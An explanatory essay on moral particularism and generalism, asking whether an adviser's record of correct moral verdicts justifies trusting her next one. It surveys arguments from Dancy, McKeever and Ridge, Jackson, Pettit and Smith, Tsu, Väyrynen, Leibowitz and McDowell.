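# Moral particularism and whether moral expertise can be recognised without general principles

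## The question, and the terms it needs

Moral particularism is a family of views on which sound moral thought does not depend on general moral principles, such as "keep your promises" or "do whatever produces the most happiness". On the strongest versions, there are no such principles. Moral generalism is the opposing family of views, on which morality, or at least sound thinking about it, depends on principles. The dispute is more about the structure of morality than its content, so a particularist and a generalist may agree about every action they discuss. But the dispute matters in practice when someone has to decide whether to take another person's moral advice.

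Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, asks how Jane might know that a certain act is right. One ordinary answer is that Berta, who is extremely reliable about such matters, told her so. Leibowitz, who defends particularism, counts this as a perfectly good explanation of Jane's knowledge, even though it doesn't explain why the act is right. Jane can take Berta's reliability for granted, but other people need evidence of it. The obvious evidence is Berta's track record, meaning her past verdicts and how many were correct.

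Suppose, then, that Berta's last twenty pieces of moral advice all proved right. A friend has a new problem, whether to keep a confidence that has begun to harm a third person, and Berta's advice is to break it. The friend is a novice, meaning someone who needs moral advice and lacks the adviser's ability to judge the case. Berta looks like a moral expert, someone who gives correct moral advice much more reliably than most people do. The friend might reason as follows:

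1. Berta's last twenty pieces of moral advice were all correct.
2. Twenty correct verdicts in a row are very unlikely to be luck, so Berta probably has some ability to find the right answer.
3. An ability that found the right answer in those twenty cases will probably find it in the twenty-first. (*The marked step.*)
4. So Berta's twenty-first piece of advice is probably correct.

We can grant Premise 1 for now, though it assumes a good deal, since the friend must somehow have found out that the advice was right. Premise 2 is modest, because someone who tossed a coin between two options each time would get twenty out of twenty only about once in a million attempts. The first problem is the marked step, which, on a generalist view, needs a general right-making feature, meaning one that helps to make an action right wherever it occurs.

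Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, sets out the reasoning behind that demand on his opponents' behalf in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. An action is wrong because of its other, non-moral features, for example that it was a lie or that it hurt someone. A good judge detects those features in the ordinary way and then works out whether they make the action wrong. Unless this ability is magic, it must rest on at least an implicit knowledge of regularities that connect non-moral features with moral ones, and principles state such regularities. Without them, the argument goes, Berta's successes give no reason to trust her judgement of the next case, because whatever made the seventh action right might be missing from the twenty-first, or might be present and count against it.

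Some demand of this kind is fair. In *Moral advice and moral theory*, Leibowitz (2008) imagines watching about half of the Red Sox's games in a season and finding that the team won far more often when he watched. It would be rash to expect the team to win the next game just because he will be watching. A past coincidence supports a prediction only if we also have some account of how the two things are related, though Leibowitz allows that an overwhelming run of coincidences may be a reason to suspect that such an account exists. The friend likewise needs some account of how Berta's calling an act right is related to its being right. It is much less obvious that this account has to mention a feature common to right actions.

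### Reasons that change from case to case

Most particularists start from holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts for an action in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. Atomists hold that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason in every case, and on the same side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Over a relaxed dinner, the fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it. When someone at the table is struggling through an apology, the same fact may be a reason to keep quiet, because a laugh would hurt. For someone reading out a safety notice, it may not count either way.

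Holists have names for the circumstances that produce these shifts. At the dinner, the reason for making the remark is that it is funny. The fact that the company will appreciate it is an enabler, a circumstance that lets the funniness be a reason but is not a further reason itself. If the remark is also offensive, the offence may be a disabler, which stops the funniness from being a reason at all rather than outweighing it. An unduly sombre mood can be an intensifier, which makes the funniness a stronger reason than usual, and the fact that everyone heard the joke last week would be an attenuator, which makes it a weaker one.

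Holism depends on the distinction between reasons and this background. An atomist can reply that the full reason was that the remark was funny, harmless and welcome, and that this reason always counts the same way. Dancy answers with the example of a promise. Having promised to do something is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody extracted the promise by threats is not a further reason, but only allows the promise to count as one. Combining the promise with all such conditions guarantees that there is a reason among them, but the combination is not itself a reason. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, doubts that examples alone can settle the matter, since each side interprets them using its own judgement of what exactly the reason is.

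Even if the holists are right, the friend's inference does not fail on that ground alone. Holism is a claim about what is possible, so it allows that some features in fact always count the same way. It also presupposes that features recur, since a feature can change its bearing between cases only if it appears in more than one. Holism is compatible with principles too, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who wrote a book-length critique of particularism, show with a toy theory. In this theory, the fact that an action would promote pleasure is a reason to do it if and only if the pleasure is not sadistic, and the fact that it would promote pain is a reason against it. An action is right if and only if it yields at least as great a balance of reason-giving pleasures over pains as any alternative. The theory is holistic because pleasure is a reason in some cases and not in others, yet it can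 be stated in full in two or three sentences.

The reviewer of their book *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that one can rewrite the theory with "non-sadistic pleasure" as the reason. The rewritten theory is plainly atomist and gives the same verdict as the original on every action, so the original may not have been holistic in any interesting sense. This dispute need not matter to the friend, because Berta could learn the pattern on either wording and apply it to the twenty-first case. The reviewer also suggests a stronger holism, on which an unlimited number of features might serve as reasons or enablers, and that version would give the friend reason to worry.

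### Why a complete description is not a principle

Both sides accept supervenience, the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. If Ann was right to break a confidence and Ben was wrong to, their cases must also differ in some non-moral way, such as what the secret was or who stood to lose by its being told.

Supervenience can seem to give generalism an easy proof. We can describe in full detail the whole world in which a right action occurs. Let G be the property of occurring in a world of exactly that description, and let M be the property of being right. It follows from supervenience that, necessarily, every action with G also has M, □∀x(Gx → Mx). If we do the same for every other possible right action and join the descriptions with "or", we get a generalisation that covers all right actions and has no exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of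 Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out this construction step by step.

Generalists and particularists agree that a statement linking a complete description of an act and its world to a moral verdict is not a moral principle. Such a description includes a mass of irrelevant detail, such as Väyrynen's example that the act took place east of Hollywood. It may also be too complex for a human being to think. Most importantly, the statement doesn't explain the verdict. As Leibowitz remarks, nobody would accept that an act is right because any act in a world indistinguishable from this one is right. A principle, in the sense under dispute, has to pick out the features that bear on the verdict. It also has to apply to cases that have not happened, so a summary of past cases does not qualify, though particularists can accept such summaries as useful reminders. They can also accept "murder is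 wrong" if "murder" simply means wrongful killing.

Supervenience helps the friend only a little. It would settle the twenty-first case only if that case matched an earlier one in every detail. But it does guarantee that if a new case calls for a different answer, something else about the case is different too, so there is always something for Berta to notice. Whether the endless list of descriptions shares anything that can be stated in non-moral terms is a separate question, and those who think it doesn't call rightness "shapeless".

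### What makes an act right, and what to follow

Philosophers use "principle" both for standards, which explain why actions are right or wrong, and for guides, which people can follow when deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" may explain what success is, but it is useless to an investor who has to choose today, and "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice. Utilitarians typically treat the principle of utility as a standard and rely on common-sense maxims for daily decisions. Kant seems to have meant his categorical imperative, the demand to act only on maxims that one could will as universal law, as both a standard and a guide.

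Standards can be overall or contributory. "Lying is wrong" is an overall principle if it means that every lie is wrong, whatever can be said in its favour. It is a contributory principle if it means that being a lie always counts against an action, which may still be right on balance. Present-day particularists oppose both kinds of principle.

"Do what Berta advises" is a guide and could not be a standard, since her advice does not make it right to break the confidence. Leibowitz sets two conditions on a good guide. People must be able to use it, which rules out "do whatever is morally right". And they must be more likely to act rightly if they follow it than if they do not, which rules out "act only in ways that you believe will soon bring you pleasure". If many people face moral decisions and only some follow the guide, it meets the second condition if the followers have a higher ratio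 of right choices to wrong ones than the rest, even if most of their choices are wrong. The friend can use "do what Berta advises", and the four-line inference is meant to show that it meets the second condition.

Leibowitz adds that if a guide is good, a moral theory should be able to explain why. The guide must somehow track features that matter morally, or its success would be a mystery. This requirement is weaker than what the marked step is supposed to need, because the explanation need not contain a principle without exceptions. A particularist can say that what sensible people weigh when they deliberate typically does matter in the case before them. The friend may reasonably wonder why that is typically so.

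### Which particularism threatens the inference

Some writers use "particularism" for views that hardly anyone rejects. Chappell (2005), in a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* that shares the book's title, complains that some people use it for the views that particulars deserve attention and that nobody should make moral decisions mechanically, both of which generalists can accept. McKeever and Ridge distinguish five more contentious theses, and Berta's friend has reason to fear only some of them.

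*Principle eliminativism* is the thesis that there are no true moral principles. If the marked step needs a general right-making feature, this thesis threatens it, and how seriously depends on which principles are rejected. Someone who rejects only overall principles can still think that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an action, and Berta could track features of that sort and weigh them by judgement. Others reject exceptionless principles but keep defeasible generalisations, which are general claims that remain true although they have exceptions. The threat is greatest on Dancy's more radical view, which also rejects contributory principles, such as the one about promises. But it also undermines the friend's earlier reasoning. If finding the right answer reliably required a general feature, and there were none, Berta could not have had that ability in the first twenty cases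 either. Her record would have to be a fluke, and premise 2, which comes before the marked step, would be false.

*Principle scepticism* is the more cautious view that there is no good reason to believe any moral principles are true. A general right-making feature might exist, but the friend would not be justified in relying on it. An impressive record of advice makes this view harder to defend, because anyone who thinks that only a general pattern could explain reliable advice, and who grants that Berta's advice is reliable, has a reason to believe in a pattern.

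According to *principled particularism*, every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. The principles Berta has absorbed may therefore have covered all twenty cases and still not cover the next one. The danger to the friend is small if the new case is another broken confidence among colleagues, and larger if it comes from a way of life Berta has never encountered.

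The two remaining theses do not undermine the inference. *Principle abstinence*, the thesis that we ought not to be guided by moral principles, concerns how to deliberate, and Berta may have reached all twenty verdicts without consulting a principle. Her friend need not violate it either, since particularists allow rules of thumb, and "do what Berta advises" can be one.

*Anti-transcendental particularism* is the thesis that the possibility of moral thought and judgement does not depend on a suitable supply of principles. Väyrynen points out that it is logically weaker than eliminativism or scepticism, because someone who holds it can admit that morality has patterns and deny only that moral thought and judgement depend on them. On one natural reading, the issue is whether people can reliably make correct moral judgements without principles. Read that way, the thesis helps the friend, because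 if reliable judgement does not depend on principles, the marked step does not need one. But the thesis is purely negative, and leaves open what Berta's reliability does depend on.

### A short history

McKeever and Ridge (2020), in *The Many Moral Particularisms*, trace doubt about moral principles back at least to Aristotle. He thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part and that judgement depends on perception, though scholars disagree over whether he was a particularist. In 1929 A. C. Ewing argued, on some readings, that the only plausible principled accounts of morality were consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties, and that neither was defensible. A year later W. D. Ross proposed a list of "prima facie" duties, such as gratitude, each of which always carries some weight, but he saw no use in exceptionless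 principles about what to do overall. R. M. Hare then defended a strong requirement that moral judgements be universalisable, which Dancy took to imply that a reason in one context is the same reason in every other. John McDowell, drawing on Aristotle, wrote in 1979 that one knows what to do by being "a certain kind of person" and not by applying universal principles. Dancy called the conclusions of *Moral Reasons* (1993) the mirror image of Hare's, but by *Ethics without Principles* (2004) he had moved towards the weaker claim that moral thought does not depend on principles. David McNaughton, influenced by McDowell and by Dancy's early work, argued in *Moral Vision* (1988) that particularism can explain why people might reasonably be suspicious of the idea of a moral expert.

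## The case that a reliable moral judge must follow a pattern

Generalists can fill the gap in the friend's reasoning. Suppose Berta got her twenty verdicts right because she has grasped a regularity that connects the non-moral facts of a case with the right answer. If the regularity also holds in the twenty-first case, her successes are a reason to trust her next verdict, much as a pupil's twenty correct sums are a reason to trust the next one. Generalists have three arguments, each more ambitious than the last, that any reliable moral judge must have grasped something like this. The argument from detection, if it works, shows that a good judge knows some regularities, perhaps without being able to state them. The argument from learning would show that all right actions share a pattern. The argument from practical wisdom, the ability to reach moral knowledge reliably across a wide range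 of situations, would show that a finite set of principles covers the whole of morality.

### Detection without magic

Dancy sets out the argument from detection on his opponents' behalf. It holds that unless good moral judgement is magic, it must rest on at least implicit knowledge of regularities. The argument is hard to dismiss because this knowledge can be implicit. Berta may insist that she consulted no principle and simply saw that her friend should break the confidence, but what judging feels like to her is poor evidence of what her judgement depends on. People also simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although rules govern grammar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry on the dispute points out. McKeever and Ridge argue similarly that expert chess players, who may seem to just see which move to make, still follow rules, only more sophisticated ones. The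 Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Principled Ethics* finds their reasons for thinking so to be good.

Particularists can accept that a good judge has only the non-moral features of a case to go on. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy also agrees that experienced judges know something general. But he thinks they know the range of differences a feature can make, and that these differences need have nothing in common. He compares this to knowing the word "and". The word often joins two statements, but it does something different in "two and two make four", and something different again at the start of an indignant question to a child who should be in bed. Competent speakers understand all these uses without comparing them to a central case. Similarly, Berta may know that having heard something in confidence is usually a reason to keep quiet, but may be no reason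 once the secret is out, and may even be a reason to speak if the other person confided in her only to make her an accomplice.

Generalists will ask how Berta knows which of these differences the confidence makes in this case. If other features of the case settle the question, there seems to be a regularity after all, though a complicated one. If nothing settles it, she is guessing. Dancy grants that when a feature counts for one action and against another, there must be an explanation, which will presumably point to some further difference between the cases. He denies only that this restores a general account of how the feature works. His position is coherent, but it doesn't help the friend predict whether Berta will judge a new case correctly, because the explanation becomes available only after someone has looked closely at that case.

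A similar difficulty arises over learning from experience, which Dancy thinks harder to answer than the other doubts about whether particularists can count moral thought as rational. An adolescent who has never accepted that tact is a virtue comes to see its importance in one case, and can then be tactful in others. Generalists can easily explain this by supposing that the adolescent has extracted a principle. On Dancy's account, the earlier case has taught the adolescent what to look out for. One may infer that a feature that mattered there might well matter here, but not that it must. The friend does not need "must", since the marked step leads only to a probable conclusion. But "might well" is weaker than "probably", and a judge who knew only what might matter would still have to work out what actually matters in the new case.

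Dancy also argues in reply that generalists cannot explain how anyone learns the regularities. Ross believed that when we notice that a feature, such as a promise, counts in favour of an action in one case, we immediately grasp that it must do so in every case. This would make sense if calling a feature relevant meant that it would decide the issue wherever it was the only relevant feature. But that is true of any feature, so we learn nothing about promises from it. Nor can we ask what would happen if the promise were the action's only feature, because no action has only one. Dancy compares this to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining the match with nobody else on the field. This is a good objection to Ross, who thought a single case could reveal a principle, but not to a generalist who thinks people learn moral regularities gradually from many cases, as children learn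 grammar.

### Learning "right" from examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, base an argument on this kind of learning. They begin with how moral verdicts depend on descriptive information. In their example, we judge an action wrong when we learn that it involves breaking a promise, right when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

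Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument in order to resist it. People are finite, so they must learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples. After enough examples they can apply the word correctly to new actions, and this ability is what it means to be competent with a concept. They cannot be remembering the answers, because they have never come across these actions before. The best explanation, according to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, is that the old and new cases have something in common that learners have learned to recognise. This shared feature may be enormously complex, and the learners may be unable to put it into words.

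If the argument works, it refutes shapelessness, the thesis that right actions have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-moral terms. Philosophers make the same claim about other moral concepts, such as cruelty. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's examples of how one can be cruel, which include kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. A doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. It is hard to explain what the cruel acts share, and why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Shapelessness suits those particularists who think that no principle can link the non-moral with the moral, because if all right actions shared a non-moral property, a principle could link that property with rightness.

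Wittgenstein's remarks about games offer one way to defend the thesis. Suppose that G1, G2, G3 and G4 are games. G1 and G2 share a feature F1, G2 and G3 share F2, and G3 and G4 share F3, but no feature belongs to all four. If right actions resemble one another only in this overlapping way, they have nothing in common except that they are right. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that the games do have something in common, namely that each has F1 or F2 or F3. Someone who knows these features can look for them in a fifth game, whereas a list of the first four games would be no help. This makes the disjunction more useful than the property of being one of those four, which any four things share trivially. But the disjunction may also apply to things that are not games. If F1 is having rules, for example, many other things have it too, so the disjunction does not distinguish games from them.

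It is also unclear whose ability the argument explains. Almost everyone understands the word "right", including Berta's friend, who needs advice, and people with terrible moral views. Simon Blackburn, quoted by Väyrynen, says that bad people "moralize badly, but need not be confused". If all these people are competent, competence can't explain why Berta is so much more reliable than the rest. But if competence includes getting new cases right, many ordinary speakers may not be competent. The argument helps the friend more when we apply it to Berta directly. She learned from finitely many cases and gets new ones right, and the best explanation may be that she has learned to recognise something that right actions share.

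This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its critics mostly offer other explanations. Dancy appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people learn most concepts through prototypical properties, which typical members of a group have and others may lack. Tsu reports that Rosch's subjects identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins. This is easier to explain if they were comparing each animal with a typical bird than if they were checking for something that all birds share. A moral learner might similarly compare new cases with typical betrayals or typical kindnesses.

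But Rosch's experiments are about how people classify things, and things may have something in common that people don't use to classify them. Penguins share an ancestry with all other birds, however long people take to recognise them as birds. McKeever and Ridge even regard their own generalism as compatible with prototype theory, as Leibowitz notes. The appeal to prototypes works better against the inference that Jackson, Pettit and Smith draw, because it explains how people could judge new cases without having recognised anything common to them all. If Berta judges by prototypes, her friend should trust her more about typical problems than about unusual ones.

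Jay Garfield objects that people have finite minds and so can learn only patterns that are short and clear, yet hardly anyone has tried to state what all games have in common. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people spoke grammatically long before anyone wrote a grammar. Tsu makes a stronger objection, that Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not explain how people with ordinary minds learn a pattern too complex to state.

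Tsu also draws on McDowell's explanation that the unity comes from the people who use a concept rather than the things they apply it to. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents, and a Chinese observer sees this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they count as pious, because he does not share the way of life that gives the concept its point. If moral concepts are like this, Berta can apply them to new cases because she belongs to a practice, and her friend has reason to trust her within it. But the foreigner would also be confused if the acts had a pattern that only insiders had learned to notice. Tsu acknowledges that McDowell claims only that the acts themselves need not have a pattern, which is compatible with their having one.

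### Whether the things we call right could be a mess

Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a further argument that does not depend on how people learn. They regard it as a platitude that predicates apply to things because of how those things are. This is why people who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who object to contraception as unnatural have to explain why they do not object to spectacles. If right actions had nothing in common at the non-moral level, speakers would be consistently applying a single word to a mess, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith find incredible.

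Tsu asks what "consistently" means here. It may mean following a rule, but some rules group together very different things. Philosophers invented the word "grue" for anything that looks green if examined today or earlier, and anything that looks blue if examined after today. One could follow this rule perfectly, though the two colours are unrelated. Tsu's more realistic example is jade, a word people use for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure, chemical composition and sometimes colour. So using a word consistently does not prove that the things it applies to are alike. Tsu adds that whether two things are alike depends on how one measures similarity, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith supply no measure.

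The example of jade supports shapelessness less than Tsu thinks. He dismisses "jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial disjunction that nobody would bother to deny. But unlike the four individual games on the list, jadeite and nephrite are kinds, so a gemmologist who can recognise both will correctly classify a stone that nobody has seen before. If rightness were like jade, it would have no single underlying nature, and no one principle would explain why actions are right. Berta could still have learned to recognise both kinds of right action, and her record would then support her next verdict. The friend needs a pattern that carries over to new cases, and such a pattern may fall well short of a moral theory.

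Väyrynen instead asks whether shapelessness has anything to do with morality in particular. On a weak reading of the thesis, the meaning of a word like "right" includes no non-moral pattern, so understanding the word does not reveal one. On a strong reading, there is no such pattern to find, even for someone who investigates which actions are right. The weak reading is harmless to the friend, because Berta could have learned the pattern from experience. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong reading. The boldest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that the strong reading is true for all we know, which leaves open that it is false.

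The usual reason for accepting shapelessness is that no non-moral description seems to capture everything a moral concept covers. Väyrynen quotes Simon Kirchin's example of a young child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it with her might be cruel, but it might be kind if the chocolate is likely to rot her teeth. Sharing might still be kinder if someone has hurt her feelings and she needs comforting. We could keep adding details indefinitely, so someone who knew only the non-moral features of past acts of kindness could not reliably pick out the next one.

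Väyrynen replies that the same is true of concepts that have nothing to do with value. It is hard to specify which experiences are painful without relying on an understanding of pain, and philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" or "red" in independent terms. In biology, the terms for an organism's structures may not match any grouping of genes, since an organism can lose a gene and still develop normally. Väyrynen concludes that shapelessness has few special implications for ethics. It does not even rule out hedged principles, which each link one sort of action with rightness, other things being equal.

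The comparison with pain helps the friend. If a vet has been right twenty times about whether an animal was in pain, we have good reason to trust the vet's next diagnosis, even if no one has defined pain in other terms. If rightness is shapeless only in the way that pain may be, its shapelessness is no reason to distrust Berta. The comparison also weakens the argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith, since the vet's success does not seem to require a pattern that runs through all cases of pain. A generalist may answer that the vet relies on signs, such as a limp or a change in appetite, and that these signs are enough of a pattern. That answer would save the prediction about Berta, but the generalist would have to give up the claim that all right actions have something in common.

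### A checklist for every situation

McKeever and Ridge are generalists, but they don't think an analysis of moral concepts can settle the dispute. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, they see considerable force in G. E. Moore's open question argument. Whatever non-moral property someone offers as the meaning of "right", a person who understands the word can still sensibly ask whether actions with that property are right. Their own two-stage argument in *Principled Ethics* (2006) starts from the existence of moral knowledge, which particularists typically accept.

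In the first stage, McKeever and Ridge argue for hedged principles. People often know what is right from a short description, as when the friend told Berta a few facts about the confidence and left out thousands. McKeever and Ridge think that such limited information could never justify a moral verdict unless some principles held at least by default. One of their examples is roughly that if an action would be pleasant, that is a reason to do it unless something else about the situation explains why it is not. Leibowitz calls this the "Knowledge to Principles" argument in *A defense of a particularist research program* (2009).

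Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, is suspicious of the idea that evidence can justify a conclusion only if a true hedged principle connects the two. Someone who has seen a hundred swans, all white, may be justified in concluding that all swans are white, but it is far from clear that this depends on a true hedged principle about what a hundred white swans show. Someone who trusts an adviser's next piece of advice because the earlier advice was good is also reasoning inductively. If Schroeder is right, that trust might be justified even though no hedged principle connects the earlier advice with the next piece.

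The second stage removes the hedges. McKeever and Ridge hold that a practically wise person has internalised a finite, manageable set of principles that have no exceptions and together cover all of morality. As Leibowitz describes their model, she has something like a mental checklist. For the friend's problem, she would first check for every kind of feature that can be a moral reason, and find the promise of secrecy and the harm to a third person. Then she would check for possible enablers and disablers, such as whether anyone extracted the promise by threats. If disablers can themselves be disabled, she needs a further list. She would next consider circumstances that strengthen or weaken a reason, such as how serious the harm is. Finally, she would find the principle that covers this combination and deduce what the friend should do.

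The main reason to believe in such a checklist is that practical wisdom seems to extend to unfamiliar situations. McKeever and Ridge imagine Wanda, a wise person who visits an entirely alien culture. They think that if she had all the non-moral facts about it, she should be able to tell which of its practices are right. The checklist explains this, because she already knows which kinds of facts could matter and lacks only the facts themselves. Dancy's rival account in *Moral Reasons* is that a good judge gets it right case by case, thanks to a broad range of sensitivities, and that there is nothing more to say. McKeever and Ridge object that this doesn't explain why Wanda's sensitivities should still work in a culture so different from her own.

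Leibowitz thinks that the checklist poorly explains even ordinary moral knowledge. Suppose that someone's list lacks an item that makes no difference in the case at hand. She reaches the right verdict, but she would have reached the same verdict if the item had been present and had made that verdict wrong, so it is doubtful that she knows she is right. People would then have no moral knowledge of their own unless they had the complete lists and principles, though they could still learn from others. It is difficult to see how children could gradually acquire such knowledge. We also do not think of other judgements in this way, since people can know that an act is dangerous without knowing in advance everything that could make an act dangerous. Leibowitz suggests instead that wise people use the same mental processes as everyone else but use them better.

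This objection matters less to the friend, who wants correct advice and need not care whether Berta strictly knows it is correct. An incomplete checklist gives the right answer whenever the missing items make no difference. But the generalist would then be explaining Berta's success without a complete set of exceptionless principles, and a particularist could do that too.

Leibowitz considers whether McKeever and Ridge mean the checklist as a rational reconstruction of wise judgement rather than a description of what happens in a wise person's head. They offer no psychological evidence for it, and people who classify cases by prototypes do not run through lists. However, an explanation must be true to explain anything. An unconscious checklist would also conflict with McKeever and Ridge's statement that the wise person can articulate all the considerations that might be in play. Weakening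 the model could make it more believable, but then some moral knowledge would not depend on exceptionless principles, and the argument against particularism would fail.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out a generalist reply to part of this. *Modus ponens* is the rule that allows one to infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". We may say that someone reasons well because she has grasped this rule, without supposing that she ever uses it as a premise. Wise people might grasp moral principles in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that principles can be implicit, but logicians can write *modus ponens* down and check it without relying on anyone's success in reasoning. As Leibowitz observes, McKeever and Ridge have not identified the exceptionless principles from which a wise person could deduce her verdicts.

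The same gap affects another of McKeever and Ridge's arguments. Purely empirical investigation seems unable to reveal that an act is right, yet it is contingent that a particular act has the features that make it right. McKeever and Ridge can explain this, because on their view we know a principle independently of experience and learn from experience that the act falls under it. Dancy has to say that we can know contingent moral facts independently of experience, which Leibowitz agrees is unattractive. But until someone finds the principles, generalists cannot show how any particular piece of moral knowledge rests on them.

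Critics also doubt that wisdom extends as far as McKeever and Ridge suppose. Leibowitz imagines giving Wanda a supercomputer that can report the position and properties of every fundamental particle in the alien world. She would then have all the facts, but it is hard to believe that she could tell right from wrong by consulting the machine, or that we would recognise this ability as practical wisdom. He then introduces Wendy, who is as reliable as Wanda in familiar surroundings and others like them, and can justify her judgements just as well, but cannot form moral judgements in a radically alien environment. This does not clearly show that Wendy lacks wisdom. If she is wise, a theory of practical wisdom can explain her abilities without explaining Wanda's, and Leibowitz believes that a particularist account of moral skill can explain Wendy's.

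Schroeder has the same doubt about scope. McKeever and Ridge think that particularists must accept their conception of practical wisdom because particularists are not moral sceptics. But rejecting scepticism only requires accepting that there is some moral knowledge, not that anyone could judge correctly in any completely new circumstances. Schroeder thinks their discussion of how readers respond to fiction supports the claim considerably better, and it does give Wanda's case some plausibility, since readers morally judge characters in invented worlds where they have never lived. Still, humans write novels for other humans, so a reader's success is closer to Wendy's than to Wanda's.

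Schroeder's deeper objection concerns reasons for belief. McKeever and Ridge accept that anything can be evidence for anything, and that almost anything can defeat that evidence. A detective may learn something from mud on a shoe or a dog that did not bark. No one could list every possible clue or every fact that might undermine one, yet detectives sometimes know who committed the crime. If knowledge in general does not require a short list of possible reasons and defeaters, it is unclear why moral knowledge should. McKeever and Ridge could reply that there are fewer possible moral reasons than reasons for belief, but they cannot infer this merely from the fact that people know things.

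### What generalists can tell Berta's friend

A generalist would add a line between premise 2 and the marked step, stating that Berta's ability consists in grasping a pattern that connects the non-moral features of cases with the right answers, and that this pattern also covers the twenty-first case. Her twenty verdicts then support the friend's prediction indirectly, as evidence that she has grasped the pattern.

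How far the friend can project the record depends on how much of the pattern Berta has grasped. If she is like Wanda, the friend can trust her about anything, provided she has the facts. If she has grasped only part of the pattern, the friend can trust her where that part applies. Twenty correct verdicts fit both possibilities, just as a run of green emeralds fits both "green" and "grue" until tomorrow. It would help to know what the cases were. If all were about secrets among colleagues, they are good evidence that Berta understands such secrets, but much weaker evidence that she knows what a daughter owes to a father who has treated her badly.

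## The case for moral skill without principles

Particularists can accept that Berta's twenty correct verdicts are evidence of an ability she will also use in the twenty-first case, but they deny that this ability has to consist in grasping principles. They think it is more like good eyesight or skill at riding a motorcycle. We expect a good rider to get round the next bend without supposing that one formula covers every bend, and the friend might trust Berta in the same way.

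### Seeing what a situation calls for

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) starts with a kind person, whom others can rely on to behave kindly when the situation requires it. A lioness who defends her cubs is reliable too, but she acts from instinct. The kind person acts because the situation calls for kindness, so on each occasion she must be aware that it does. McDowell therefore describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement, and calls it a sort of perceptual capacity. Because this sensitivity is reliable, what she learns through it counts as knowledge. She doesn't need the concept of kindness, as long as she sees the act as the thing to do.

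Kindness takes more than sensitivity to other people's feelings. Sometimes a decision will upset one person, but what matters is that someone else has a right to it. A truly kind person must be able to tell when that is so, so she must also be fair. Since any of the virtues may bear on the same situation, McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one without possessing them all. On his view, virtue is a single complex sensitivity, and words like "kindness" and "fairness" only mark similarities among the things it leads people to do.

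If he is right, a record of only cases about secrets may be better evidence about other problems than it first appears. Questions of fairness, loyalty or courage can all arise over a secret, so nobody could be fully reliable about secrets without being sensitive to these things. But twenty cases cannot establish that Berta is fully reliable. If only one consideration mattered in each, they didn't test the rest of her sensitivity.

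McDowell also describes what the virtuous person sees. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for the friend and her awareness of the trouble explain what she did, but they would equally explain the behaviour of someone who thought she ought to be at the party and stayed away anyway. To understand the act as virtuous, we also have to understand why the friend's trouble stood out to the virtuous person as the fact that mattered. McDowell thinks that her whole conception of how to live shows in what stands out to her, and that she has no ranking of concerns she could have written down in advance.

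She also does not weigh the reasons on each side, because on McDowell's account the reason she acts on silences the others. A courageous person who sees that he must stay does not treat the danger as a reason to run, even an outweighed one. Someone who is tempted to run but stays has self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue. On this account, once Berta sees the harm to the third person as decisive, the promise of secrecy would be no reason at all to keep quiet. That seems too strong, since the friend may still owe an apology to whoever confided the secret.

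McDowell holds that nobody could reduce such an outlook to a code. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically would in some cases strike even their author as wrong, and not necessarily because the author had changed their mind. Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, points out that McDowell uses "codify" narrowly, to mean stating exhaustive principles from which a verdict can be deduced given the facts. McDowell's argument therefore leaves room for looser generalisations of the kind Aristotle accepted.

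### Whether a rule would make the next case safer

McDowell argues that a rule gives no more assurance about the next case than a sensitivity does, though a generalist may feel otherwise. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, insisting that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote before is compatible with this. We tend to imagine that understanding a rule is a mental mechanism that produces the right numbers, but our only evidence for the mechanism is the finite stretch of behaviour we have already seen. McDowell calls the mechanism "an idle intervening step" between that evidence and our expectation about what the pupil will write next.

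He thinks we are right to be confident that pupils will not go astray like this, but he wants to change our view of what that confidence rests on. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who held that people go on using words in the same way because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of which things are similar, and that nothing deeper guarantees they will.

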